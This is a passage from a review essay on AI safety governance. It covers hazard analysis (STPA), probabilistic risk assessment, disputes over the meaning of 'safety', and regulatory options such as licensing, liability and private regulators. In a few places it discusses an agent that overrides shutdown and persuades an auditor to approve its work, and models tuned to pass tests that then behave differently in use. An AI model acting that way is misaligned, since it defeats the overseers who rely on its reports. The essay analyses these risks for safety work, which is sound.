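It is less clear how much of this an ordinary brainstorm would have missed. Mylius compared the results with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same scenario and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit, including the overridden shutdown and an auditor whom the agent persuades to approve its work. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not have a second group brainstorm the same scenario. An experienced person could well suggest early on that managers might overrule security. The advantage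 of STPA is that the analyst has to consider this possibility for every command, even without such a person present, and that others can check which questions the analyst asked. Mylius also accepted that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

The best evidence of STPA's practical value comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight and concerned conventional software. Mylius recommended that AI companies run a similar pilot, record its cost and compare the findings with those of their current methods. The companies' safety frameworks describe these methods as workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting.

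### Probabilistic risk assessment

STPA lists ways things can go wrong but doesn't show how likely they are. For that, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of accidents from the probabilities of the events that lead to them.

Suppose pressure in a chemical tank surges once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. A relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 1,000. The tank bursts only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the expected number of bursts is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000005 a year, or one in 200,000 years. Now suppose both devices rely on the same sensor, which fails 1 time in 500 and which the first calculation left out. When the sensor fails, neither device works, so the expected number of bursts is about 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. The tank is 200 times as dangerous as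 the first calculation implied, even though the rates used in that calculation were correct.

The result is then compared with a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace modern risk thresholds to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in daily life, which he put at roughly 100 deaths a year per million people. He also saw that people do not simply add up harm. Most would consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, which is why the crushed hand and the small cuts in the press example felt so different despite having the same score.

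Researchers had tried to apply such calculations to advanced AI before 2021. In 2017 Barrett and Baum analysed a takeover by a superintelligent AI using fault trees, which work backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Koessler and Schuett thought fault trees alone were probably too simple for this, because interacting economic and political events could also lead to catastrophe.

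The most thorough treatment so far is *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It defines risk modelling as both building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It found that most published work on AI does one without the other. Companies measure what their models can do, but a capability is only a source of risk. To turn the score of 26 out of 50 in the hacking example into a risk estimate, someone must add how many attackers would use the model, whom they would attack, and how often they would succeed.

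Touzet and colleagues compared how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk modelling. They found that mature industries often make it mandatory and tie it to international standards, and that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements. A deterministic rule might require a reactor to survive the loss of any single pump, however unlikely that loss is. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI and sketch an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance set in advance.

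This somewhat weakens Leveson's objection to probabilities, since fixed rules would apply to the worst events, however likely they were estimated to be. But Touzet and colleagues admit that today's AI offers little basis for such rules. Developers do not design a model's internal workings part by part, so they cannot prove what it will never do, and the paper calls for research into AI that would allow such proofs. Until such AI exists, firm limits are easier to place around a model than inside it; for example, an agent on a computer with no network connection cannot upload the company's code, whatever it has learned.

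### Failure rates and a fixed context of use

The numbers in the tank example came from manufacturers' tests of thousands of valves, which wear out in ways that a new valve of the same type will repeat. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explained why this approach does not work for AI. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Khlaaf advised against using failure modes and effects analysis for AI models because the method assumes that parts fail at random.

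Engineers get around the problem in ordinary software by using more rigorous techniques for more critical systems, including mathematical proofs and exhaustive checks of the code. Khlaaf pointed out that these techniques do not transfer to AI models either. A model's designers determine how it learns, but the code does not reveal what it learns.

A company can estimate its model's failure rate from tests only if the test requests are a random sample of those the model will face. Engineers grade safety functions by "safety integrity levels", and the second-highest level allows a function to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Suppose a company tests whether its model's refusals meet this standard, and the model correctly refuses 3,000 randomly sampled harmful requests in a row. A model that failed exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass this test with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so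 the company can be roughly 95% confident that its model is at least that good. But attackers do not pick requests at random. Once one of them finds a wording that works and posts it online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%, and the 3,000 correct refusals are no evidence against this.

The sampling problem is part of a larger one, the lack of a fixed context of use. Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, so a safety analysis depends on how the AI is used. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), he considers hazard-based analysis difficult but feasible for AI with one job, such as reading traffic signs. But developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. A hospital that adopts such a model knows the purpose but often has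 no access to the model or its training data, so neither the developer nor the hospital can do the whole analysis.

Khlaaf proposed borrowing a solution from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and nobody certifies a "generic vehicle" for all purposes. For AI, the description would cover the application, the people involved, where things can go wrong, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake. Developers would assess the risks of each intended application separately, and Khlaaf lists applications ranging from art to defence.

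The proposal works well for a hospital or a bank. It helps less with misuse, since a criminal will not stay within the intended applications, although an analyst can at least list misuse as a hazard. It also fits a case Khlaaf did not have in mind, in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research, as in Mylius's scenario. Many of the feared accidents with advanced AI would begin there. The company knows the users, tools and data and has full access to the model, so lack of context is a weaker excuse than it is for a public chatbot.

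### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Habli's definition would surprise many people who work on AI safety, because much of the field studies alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals and values people intend. Khlaaf argued that this confuses safety with meeting a requirement. Her paper, which appeared again in June 2026, remains the clearest statement of that criticism.

In engineering, a requirement states what a system should do, such as that a self-driving car should move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do in the process, for instance by forbidding it to change lanes if this would make another driver brake or swerve sharply. A car can meet the lane requirement while violating the safety requirement. If a company equates safety with doing what people intended, it has no reason to ask who might be hurt by what they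 intended.

This is a good argument against treating alignment as proof of safety. It works best against narrow alignment, in which a system follows its user's wishes, but many researchers want systems that also avoid harming third parties. Khlaaf answered that complex systems cause harm even when they meet well-meant specifications, so a separate risk assessment is still necessary. Leveson's work on accidents without component failures supports that answer.

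But Khlaaf went further and denied that alignment is part of safety, which seems too strong. In the Codex analysis a year earlier, Khlaaf and colleagues had listed alignment among the sources of hazards, reasoning that a misaligned system may behave unsafely. That position seems better, because engineers treat a badly designed autopilot as a source of hazards in a plane and can treat a badly trained model the same way.

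### Who changed the meaning of the word?

In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accused AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they meant replacing established methods and terms with vague substitutes, which in their view helps companies sell the military AI that falls short of the usual safety standard.

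Their strongest point is that AI companies now both estimate the dangers of their own models and set the thresholds for acceptable risk. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate a risk, and society should decide through its institutions how much of it to accept. The borrowed vocabulary makes the companies' dual role harder to notice. An officer who reads "safety case" in a company's document may assume that the system meets a military standard, when the company means something much looser.

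The evidence that the companies revised the word is weaker. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini found that people have used "AI safety" mainly for future catastrophes for as long as the phrase has existed. They cite a research institute that worked on superintelligent AI and had no products to sell. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote JD Vance, the US vice-president, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They take this as a sign that the AI safety community has emptied the word of meaning, but Vance was dismissing safety concerns, which he could have done whatever the word meant.

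They also treat the idea that models might undermine their developers' safeguards as too speculative for safety engineering. But Mylius applied Leveson's method to nearly the same danger and got usable results. Established methods can handle an agent that works against its owners, provided someone includes it in the analysis.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain the widening use of "safety" in AI without blaming anyone. They borrow the term "concept creep" from psychology, where it describes how words for harm gradually expand in meaning. Starting from the meaning of "safety" in safety science, they found that its use in AI had spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They see both benefits and drawbacks in this expansion, and decline to say whether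 it is progress.

Their account fits the facts better than the accusation does, partly because it also applies to the accusers. The Codex analysis counted discrimination and the erosion of democratic structures as losses, and neither would appear in a traditional hazard analysis of a machine. The scope of system safety had also changed over time. Habli noted that the field began with physical injury and only recently added psychological wellbeing and the environment. However, the account leaves out power. A company can profit from confusion over a word even if nobody changed its meaning on purpose, so Khlaaf and Myers West could be right about the effects of the new meaning even if they are wrong about where it came from.

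### Should AI safety be a branch of safety engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, from biased hiring software to human extinction. They reject definitions that limit the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

Critics of the engineering definition object that it would exclude philosophical work on what it means to align a system with human values, arguments about why an advanced AI might seek power, and proposals to license models above a certain size. None of these use engineering methods, yet all of them aim to reduce harm, and some may succeed. The definition also influences which experts policymakers listen to, so one that excludes useful people could lead to more harm.

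Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument succeeds against the view they describe, but few people hold that view. They acknowledge that some of the writers they cite only want AI developers to learn from safety engineering, and they find the stronger view "suggested" in a paper by Weidinger and colleagues. They may also define engineering too narrowly. Dobbe, following Leveson, counts regulators and institutions as parts of the control structure, so a system safety engineer would want to analyse a licensing rule like any other control.

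Much of the disagreement comes from using "safety" to mean both a field of research and a claim about a product. A philosopher can contribute to AI safety research without ever having seen a hazard analysis, but when a company calls its model safe, safety engineers are right to ask for which use, against which harms, and by whose standard of acceptable risk.

In the most recent contribution to the dispute, *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that AI companies' safety frameworks deliver security rather than safety. Under Guide 51, safety depends on the risk that society will tolerate, and Leveson treats it as a property of the whole system. The frameworks mostly check whether a model stays within limits set by its developer, much as computer security enforces an owner's policy. Singhal grants that such limits can reduce real risks, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous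 tools, but denies that they establish safety.

Khlaaf distinguishes the terms differently, using safety to mean protecting the world from the system and security to mean protecting the system from hostile outsiders. Under Khlaaf's definition, a rule that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon is a safety measure, whereas under Singhal's it is a security measure if the developer alone decides how strict it should be. Even critics who appeal to established definitions therefore disagree on how to apply them, and an AI company that wanted to use the words correctly would have to choose whose usage to follow. The critics do agree that a developer should not be the only judge of how much risk its models may impose on everyone else.

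## From 2023: regulatory theory, licensing and liability law

If a developer should not be the only judge of how much risk its models impose on others, someone has to decide who else should judge and what powers they should have. Regulatory theory has dealt with this problem in other industries for decades. From 2023, people working on AI governance began to use it, and several scholars of regulation applied their own theories to AI.

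### Five kinds of regulation

Suppose a government wants to keep a cannery from selling soup that causes botulism, a rare but dangerous form of food poisoning. It has five broad options.

| Kind | What the cannery has to do | Works best when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptive rule | Heat every can to 121°C for three minutes | Firms are alike and the regulator knows which behaviour is safe |
| Performance standard | Keep contamination below a set level, by any method | The regulator can measure the result |
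| Management-based regulation | Find the hazards, plan controls, follow the plan and keep records | Firms differ, results are hard to measure, and firms know more than the regulator |
| Approval regulation | Get a public body to accept the safety evidence before selling a new soup | The product is well defined and tests before sale predict harm after it |
| Liability | Pay the people it poisons | Victims can prove who harmed them and the firm can afford to pay |

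Prescriptive rules have to generalise across products. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a regulator therefore needs a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. Soup meets this condition because the bacteria die at the same temperature in every factory.

A performance standard leaves the method to a cannery, but then inspectors have to measure the result. If one can in a million is contaminated, a test of 10,000 cans has about a 1% chance of finding a bad one, and the cannery can't sell the cans that inspectors have opened. Under management-based regulation, inspectors avoid this problem by checking the cannery's plan and records, but the weakness is that the company writes the plan. Food regulators in many countries use a version called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), in which a company lists its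 hazards, chooses the steps at which it can control them, and records whether each batch stayed within the limits.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability should work better than regulation. Liability works better when firms know much more about their risks than officials do, since it leaves the choice of precautions to them. It works badly when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. These criteria conflict for frontier AI, because developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability, but the feared disasters would cost more than any developer owns, which favours regulation.

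### The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation

In July 2023, 24 people from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which set the terms of the debate. The paper covers general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They argued that three problems make such models hard to regulate.

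The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. After language models were already in use, users found that just asking them to reason step by step improved their performance. A test before release can therefore miss what a model will be able to do a year later.

The second is that nobody can reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users find ways around safeguards, and the same ability may be harmless or harmful depending on context the developer never sees. For example, a company's internal newsletter and a propaganda campaign both need good copywriting.

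The third is proliferation. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run. Meta announced its LLaMA model that February and gave the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to try to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though later work found the imitation fell short.

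Many proposals at the time would have regulated AI where people use it, for example in hospitals or police forces. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would miss some of the worst risks, because criminals would not seek a sector regulator's approval and someone could steal a model before its developer released it. They concluded that regulation has to apply to developers and start during development.

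"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed three building blocks. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would get more information through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would make developers comply, and the options range from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can fine a company or bar it from the market, to licensing. This range resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries, which also starts with self-regulation.

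A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one is more unusual, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. In the US, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they may fly, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. The paper reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and warned that imposing them on the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

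The paper also cited much regulatory scholarship. George Stigler's theory of capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, supports a warning that agencies need expert staff. Work by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson on how officials get information from companies supports the second building block. Most of this material justifies general cautions, and little of it determines the design. The remedies for capture, such as a waiting period before a former regulator may join a regulated company, appear in a footnote. The paper reached two of the four levels of uptake: citation, and participation, because the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Noam Kolt co-wrote it.

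Stigler's theory also provides an objection to the paper. It predicts that established firms will seek regulation that keeps out competitors, and eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies to help smaller firms comply. The affiliations don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to scrutinize who would write the standards, since the paper proposed that AI developers pilot the practices the standards would be based on.

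Kolt had made a related argument about law in general. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023) held that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed immediate harms like biased lending and paid too little attention to rare disasters that would affect society as a whole. Companies do not bear the cost of such disasters, so markets will not prevent them. Kolt called for "algorithmic preparedness", modelled on how governments prepare for pandemics and financial crises. The paper gave lawyers a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously, but it left open how to write a law against an event that nobody can describe in advance.

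### Rules or principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two ways of writing regulation. A rule prescribes or forbids specific behaviour, as a speed limit does. A principle states a goal, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and leaves the driver to work out what it requires. Most regulation lies between the two, and some requirements in a law can be more specific than others.

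The earlier hacking example, in which a developer underestimated its model by allowing it only one attempt per task, shows the trade-off. A rule requiring ten attempts would have prevented the mistake, but a principle that developers must "test for dangerous capabilities" would not have, because the developer did test. However, if attackers later make a thousand attempts, a company can follow the ten-attempt rule and still miss the danger.

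The choice between rules and principles also depends on cost. Louis Kaplow, whose 1992 article both of these AI papers cite, argued that rules cost more to write than principles but less to apply. Suppose a detailed rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 per case to apply, while a principle costs $1 million to write and $1 million per case to apply. For five cases, the rule costs $10.5 million and the principle $6 million. For a thousand cases, the rule costs $110 million and the principle just over $1 billion. A precise speed limit is worth the expense because it applies to millions of drivers. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so on cost alone principles look better.

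Schuett and colleagues proposed two sets of questions for policymakers. The first helps them decide the maximum level of detail for a requirement. It includes whether people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. The second helps them decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and quickly build their own expertise. They also recommended making the requirements more rule-like over time.

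They listed seven assumptions behind this advice, and said anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. Some of the assumptions support opposite conclusions. Risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and regulators lack expertise, all of which favours principles. But developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, and by the paper's own reasoning this favours rules, because a company will interpret a vague duty in its own favour. Close oversight is supposed to resolve the conflict. This works only if regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate despite knowing too little to write good rules, and their ability to do so is another of the seven assumptions.

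That assumption is plausible for some tasks, since it is easier to recognize careless testing than to write a good test. But a company with a large research department can defend an inadequate practice very convincingly, so the approach's success will probably depend on how quickly governments hire people who understand testing.

The history of nuclear power is also less encouraging for AI regulation than it first looks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. But Schuett and colleagues noted that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

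Rules can also fail. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pass official emissions tests by recognising when they were being tested and running more cleanly. AI developers could also tune a model to a fixed test, deliberately or by accident, and the model might then behave differently in use.

### A drug agency for AI

Many people who wanted a licence for AI had the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. The FDA does not let a company sell a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe and that it works. The company must produce the evidence, and it earns nothing from the drug until the agency approves it. The FDA's reputation rests partly on its handling of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence and never approved the drug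 for sale in the US. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported similar approval for certain AI systems.

Two research institutes studied the FDA in detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines how the FDA oversees medical devices. The report applies the principles for high-risk devices to general-purpose AI models, with measures for each stage from the developer to the final product. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses on drugs, where the agency has more power over the industry.

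AI Now's more original argument, in the chapter *Lessons from the FDA Model*, is that regulators have to judge safety and effectiveness together, while AI policy has looked mostly at risk. A drug that causes hair loss may be acceptable for treating cancer, but nobody would approve it for headaches. Similarly, an agency cannot decide how much risk to accept from an AI product without evidence of its benefits.

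A memo by the AI Now Institute (2024) held that the FDA's approach translates best to specific applications, such as software that reads X-rays. For the general-purpose models underneath, it may be impossible to list the possible harms in advance. The institute suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks to the whole system, may be a better guide there. This is a problem for proposals to create an FDA for frontier AI, because they are aimed at general-purpose models.

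In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined more closely how well approval regulation fits AI. They defined approval regulation as required experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results, and found four areas where the fit is weak.

- **The product.** A drug is a fixed molecule at a fixed dose for a stated illness. A developer can change a model every week, and customers can train it further or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear what exactly an agency would have approved.
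- **Uncertainty.** A trial can measure how often a side effect occurs. For some harms from AI nobody knows the probability, or even what the harm would look like.
- **Spread.** Most side effects of a drug stop with the patient who takes it. Harm from AI may pass from one user or system to many others.
- **Many hands.** One company usually sponsors a drug. Separate companies may train an AI model, adapt it and sell it to the public, and an agency would have to decide which of them needs approval.

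Sampling makes the second problem worse. A model's record of refusing test requests is a weaker guide to how it will behave in use than a drug trial is to how the drug will work, because the patients in a trial resemble those who will take the drug later and none of them is trying to make it fail.

Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation. They thought governments could reconsider it after learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their work, is more optimistic. It argues that an approval regime deserves serious consideration and sets out the preparations governments should make first, three of them urgent. The two works disagree more about how soon a government could overcome the obstacles than about what the obstacles are.

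Others reject the idea outright. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a Substack essay, argues that AI tools are closely bound up with speech, so requiring approval before release could violate the US Constitution. It also objects that "proven safe" is a reassuring phrase with no clear meaning, and that people who defend computer systems need early access to powerful models. The objection to "proven safe" is weaker than it seems, because the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use and does not demand proof of absolute safety. That test is again hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no particular use.

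The most systematic criticism of licensing came from Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a Stanford group that included lawyers and computer scientists. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They observed that the measures computer scientists propose may be illegal, while those lawyers propose may be technically impossible. They use "regulatory alignment problem" to mean that a measure may fail to reduce the risk it is meant for, or may conflict with other goals. Licensing needs an agency to issue licences and agreed standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to set up, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI brief on the same work. The cost of getting a licence could also drive out smaller companies and hinder useful safety research.

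Guha and colleagues added that many of these concerns also apply to disclosure, registration and auditing. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, just as a licensing agency needs one to grant a licence. This makes their criticism fairer but less useful as an argument against licensing in particular. If every tool depends on tests that do not yet exist, developing those tests is urgent whichever tool a government prefers.

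### Company plans and private regulators

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, helped develop the theory of management-based regulation two decades before he and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, applied it to AI. They prefer to compare AI regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but only works while a person holds the other end. Politicians often call for "guardrails" on AI, but Coglianese and Crum argue that a guardrail keeps cars on an existing road, whereas AI keeps moving into uses that no regulator has mapped.

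They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. Under such a ban, a model can still discriminate by relying on postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban might even stop developers from checking whether their models discriminate. Under a management-based law, the developer would have to look for possible discrimination, test for it, act on the results and keep records that a regulator can inspect.

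Coglianese and Crum's second example is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible, though easier to see in hindsight. The reviewer might also have asked what the driver would be doing, which is probably the first thing a system safety engineer would have asked.

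The approach has a better record than most ideas in this debate. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators introduced HACCP. But they say good results are never guaranteed.

Plans can become a formality. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. As a partial remedy, Coglianese and Crum would let regulators require outside audits, more frequent monitoring or even official approval of the plan, with stricter requirements for riskier models and those with a bad record.

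Still, the evidence from food and pollution may not carry over to catastrophic risk. Health officials can count cases of food poisoning and see within a few years whether the plans work. An AI company's plan against a once-in-a-century disaster could slowly deteriorate while the company's record still looked excellent, because the plan had not yet been needed.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed handing much of the checking to private companies. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), before most of the scholarship described here. It works as follows:

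1. The government decides what outcomes regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators, which devise their own methods for achieving those outcomes.
3. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but they can choose which.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcomes, and can withdraw their licences if they do not.

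Private regulation is attractive because it could move faster than government. Private regulators can pay for technical talent and would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Unlike in self-regulation, the government sets the goals. The obvious danger is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

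The fourth step is supposed to prevent this, but it requires the government to measure outcomes. A regulatory market therefore has the same limitation as a performance standard. It could work for an outcome that happens often enough to count, such as data leaks, but would be much weaker for one that has never happened. In the later *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the model will not work in all circumstances. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of pricing AI risk, whether companies adopt them voluntarily or governments impose them.

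### Making developers pay

A company that expects to be held liable for the damage it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. Officials don't have to define the risk in advance, and the company can choose the cheapest method of prevention. As Shavell's theory predicts, this incentive is weaker when a disaster could cause more damage than the company could ever pay for. Such a disaster might also leave no working court to hear claims.

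The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate or insure. These damages would in effect make the company pay in advance for a possible catastrophe.

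Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. The company and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion, so under ordinary liability their expected cost is only $50 billion ÷ 100,000 = $500,000. They have no financial reason to care about the other $99.5 million of expected harm.

The release also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, with $20 million in damage. To recover the missing $99.5 million, the court has to set punitive damages at $99.5 million ÷ 0.01 = $9.95 billion for each such accident. The company can pay that, and its expected costs now match the expected harm:

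| | Ordinary liability | With punitive damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller accident, compensation | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Smaller accident, punitive damages | none | $99.5 million |
| Disaster, as far as the company can pay | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total expected cost | $0.7 million | $100.2 million |

A safeguard that costs $30 million and halves both probabilities would save the company $350,000 under ordinary liability, so a company that cares only about money would not buy it. With punitive damages, the safeguard would save $50.1 million, so the company would buy it.

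The example depends on the safeguard reducing both risks. If the company finds a cheap way to prevent the small accidents but not the disaster, its expected payments fall while the danger to everyone else stays almost the same. The proposal therefore works best when the near misses and the catastrophe have the same causes, and it does nothing about a catastrophe if no smaller accidents come before it.

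The court also needs the figure of 1 in 100,000, which nobody can calculate reliably. If the true chance is ten times higher, the damages should be roughly ten times higher too, which is more than the company can pay. Finally, US courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is almost 500 times the compensation. Weil's approach would therefore probably need new legislation, and legislators willing to pass it might also be willing to regulate directly.

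Weil also argued for strict liability, under which the victim need not prove the company was careless, and for compulsory insurance. Insurers might then demand safety measures, as they do from factories, and would have more experience than courts in estimating risk. But they price most risks from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.

Kierans and colleagues started from existing negligence law, which requires companies to take reasonable care. They cite a 1932 US case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Following industry custom is therefore not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards may already have some legal force, since a court could use them as evidence of what a reasonable developer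 would do.

They drew different lessons from four industries:

- **Nuclear power.** Operators are responsible for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate. An AI company could be responsible in the same way when criminals misuse its model.
- **Aviation.** Developers of aircraft software must document their work throughout its life so that authorities can audit it, and people remain accountable for what the automation does.
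- **Health care.** When a doctor acts on a computer's advice, it is hard to establish whose mistake harmed the patient.
- **Cybersecurity.** Attackers keep finding new weaknesses, so developers have a continuing duty to monitor their products and repair them.

Cybersecurity seems the closest match for misuse, because AI developers, like security teams, face opponents who adapt. The aviation lesson is harder to apply. Aircraft engineers can trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. An AI developer can document its tests and decisions in the same detail, but not the reasons for the model's behaviour.

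Kierans and colleagues say that good documentation protects responsible developers in court. That may be true on average, but a record showing that a company knew about a danger and released the model anyway is also the evidence a victim's lawyer would look for. A company that expects lawsuits may write less down, which would also undermine management-based regulation. Legal protection for honest safety records could reduce the problem but would make it harder for victims to win.

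The nuclear case also includes a precedent against Weil's proposal. In 1957 the US Congress capped operators' liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available. Kierans and colleagues admit that such a cap does nothing to limit the danger, but suggest that the government could offer one to AI companies in return for certified safety practices. In the example above, the company already ignored all damage beyond $50 billion. A cap would make such a limit part of the law, so the certified practices would have to reduce the risk enough to make up for the lost incentive. Whether they did would depend on the tests used for certification.

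### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have taken up the management-based approach more than any other. Coglianese and Crum describe it as the emerging model in new laws and directives around the world, including Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. It requires the least work from regulators at the start, and companies can adapt their existing procedures to it. Debate has since moved from whether to require plans to how strict the requirements should be and who should check that companies meet them.

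The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, which left AI liability largely to existing law. The tugboat argument matters partly because it requires no new statute.

Regulatory markets gained the support of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry. An updated version of Hadfield and Clark's paper reports that he has called for a market in companies that test AI.

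Approval regulation has kept its supporters but made the least formal progress in the US. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with federal evaluators. Steven Koonin notes in a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution that the order explicitly bars reading it as authorising mandatory licences or clearance before release. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

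## From 2023: commissioned studies of other industries

Arguments about licensing and liability for AI rely heavily on comparisons with other industries, and often on a single example, such as drug approval. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay people to study many more. He wanted short case studies of standards that companies follow for the public's benefit, whether or not a law requires them. The pay was at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours per study.

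Karnofsky thought AI companies might voluntarily adopt safety standards written by third parties, and that governments might later turn some of these into law. Such standards could make it more expensive to release a dangerous model, and could ease the pressure on a careful company to release early for fear that a careless competitor would. But people he spoke to disagreed about how such standards come about, and he had the impression that they often take a very long time. He had already done a small case study himself, on farm animal welfare, and found it useful.

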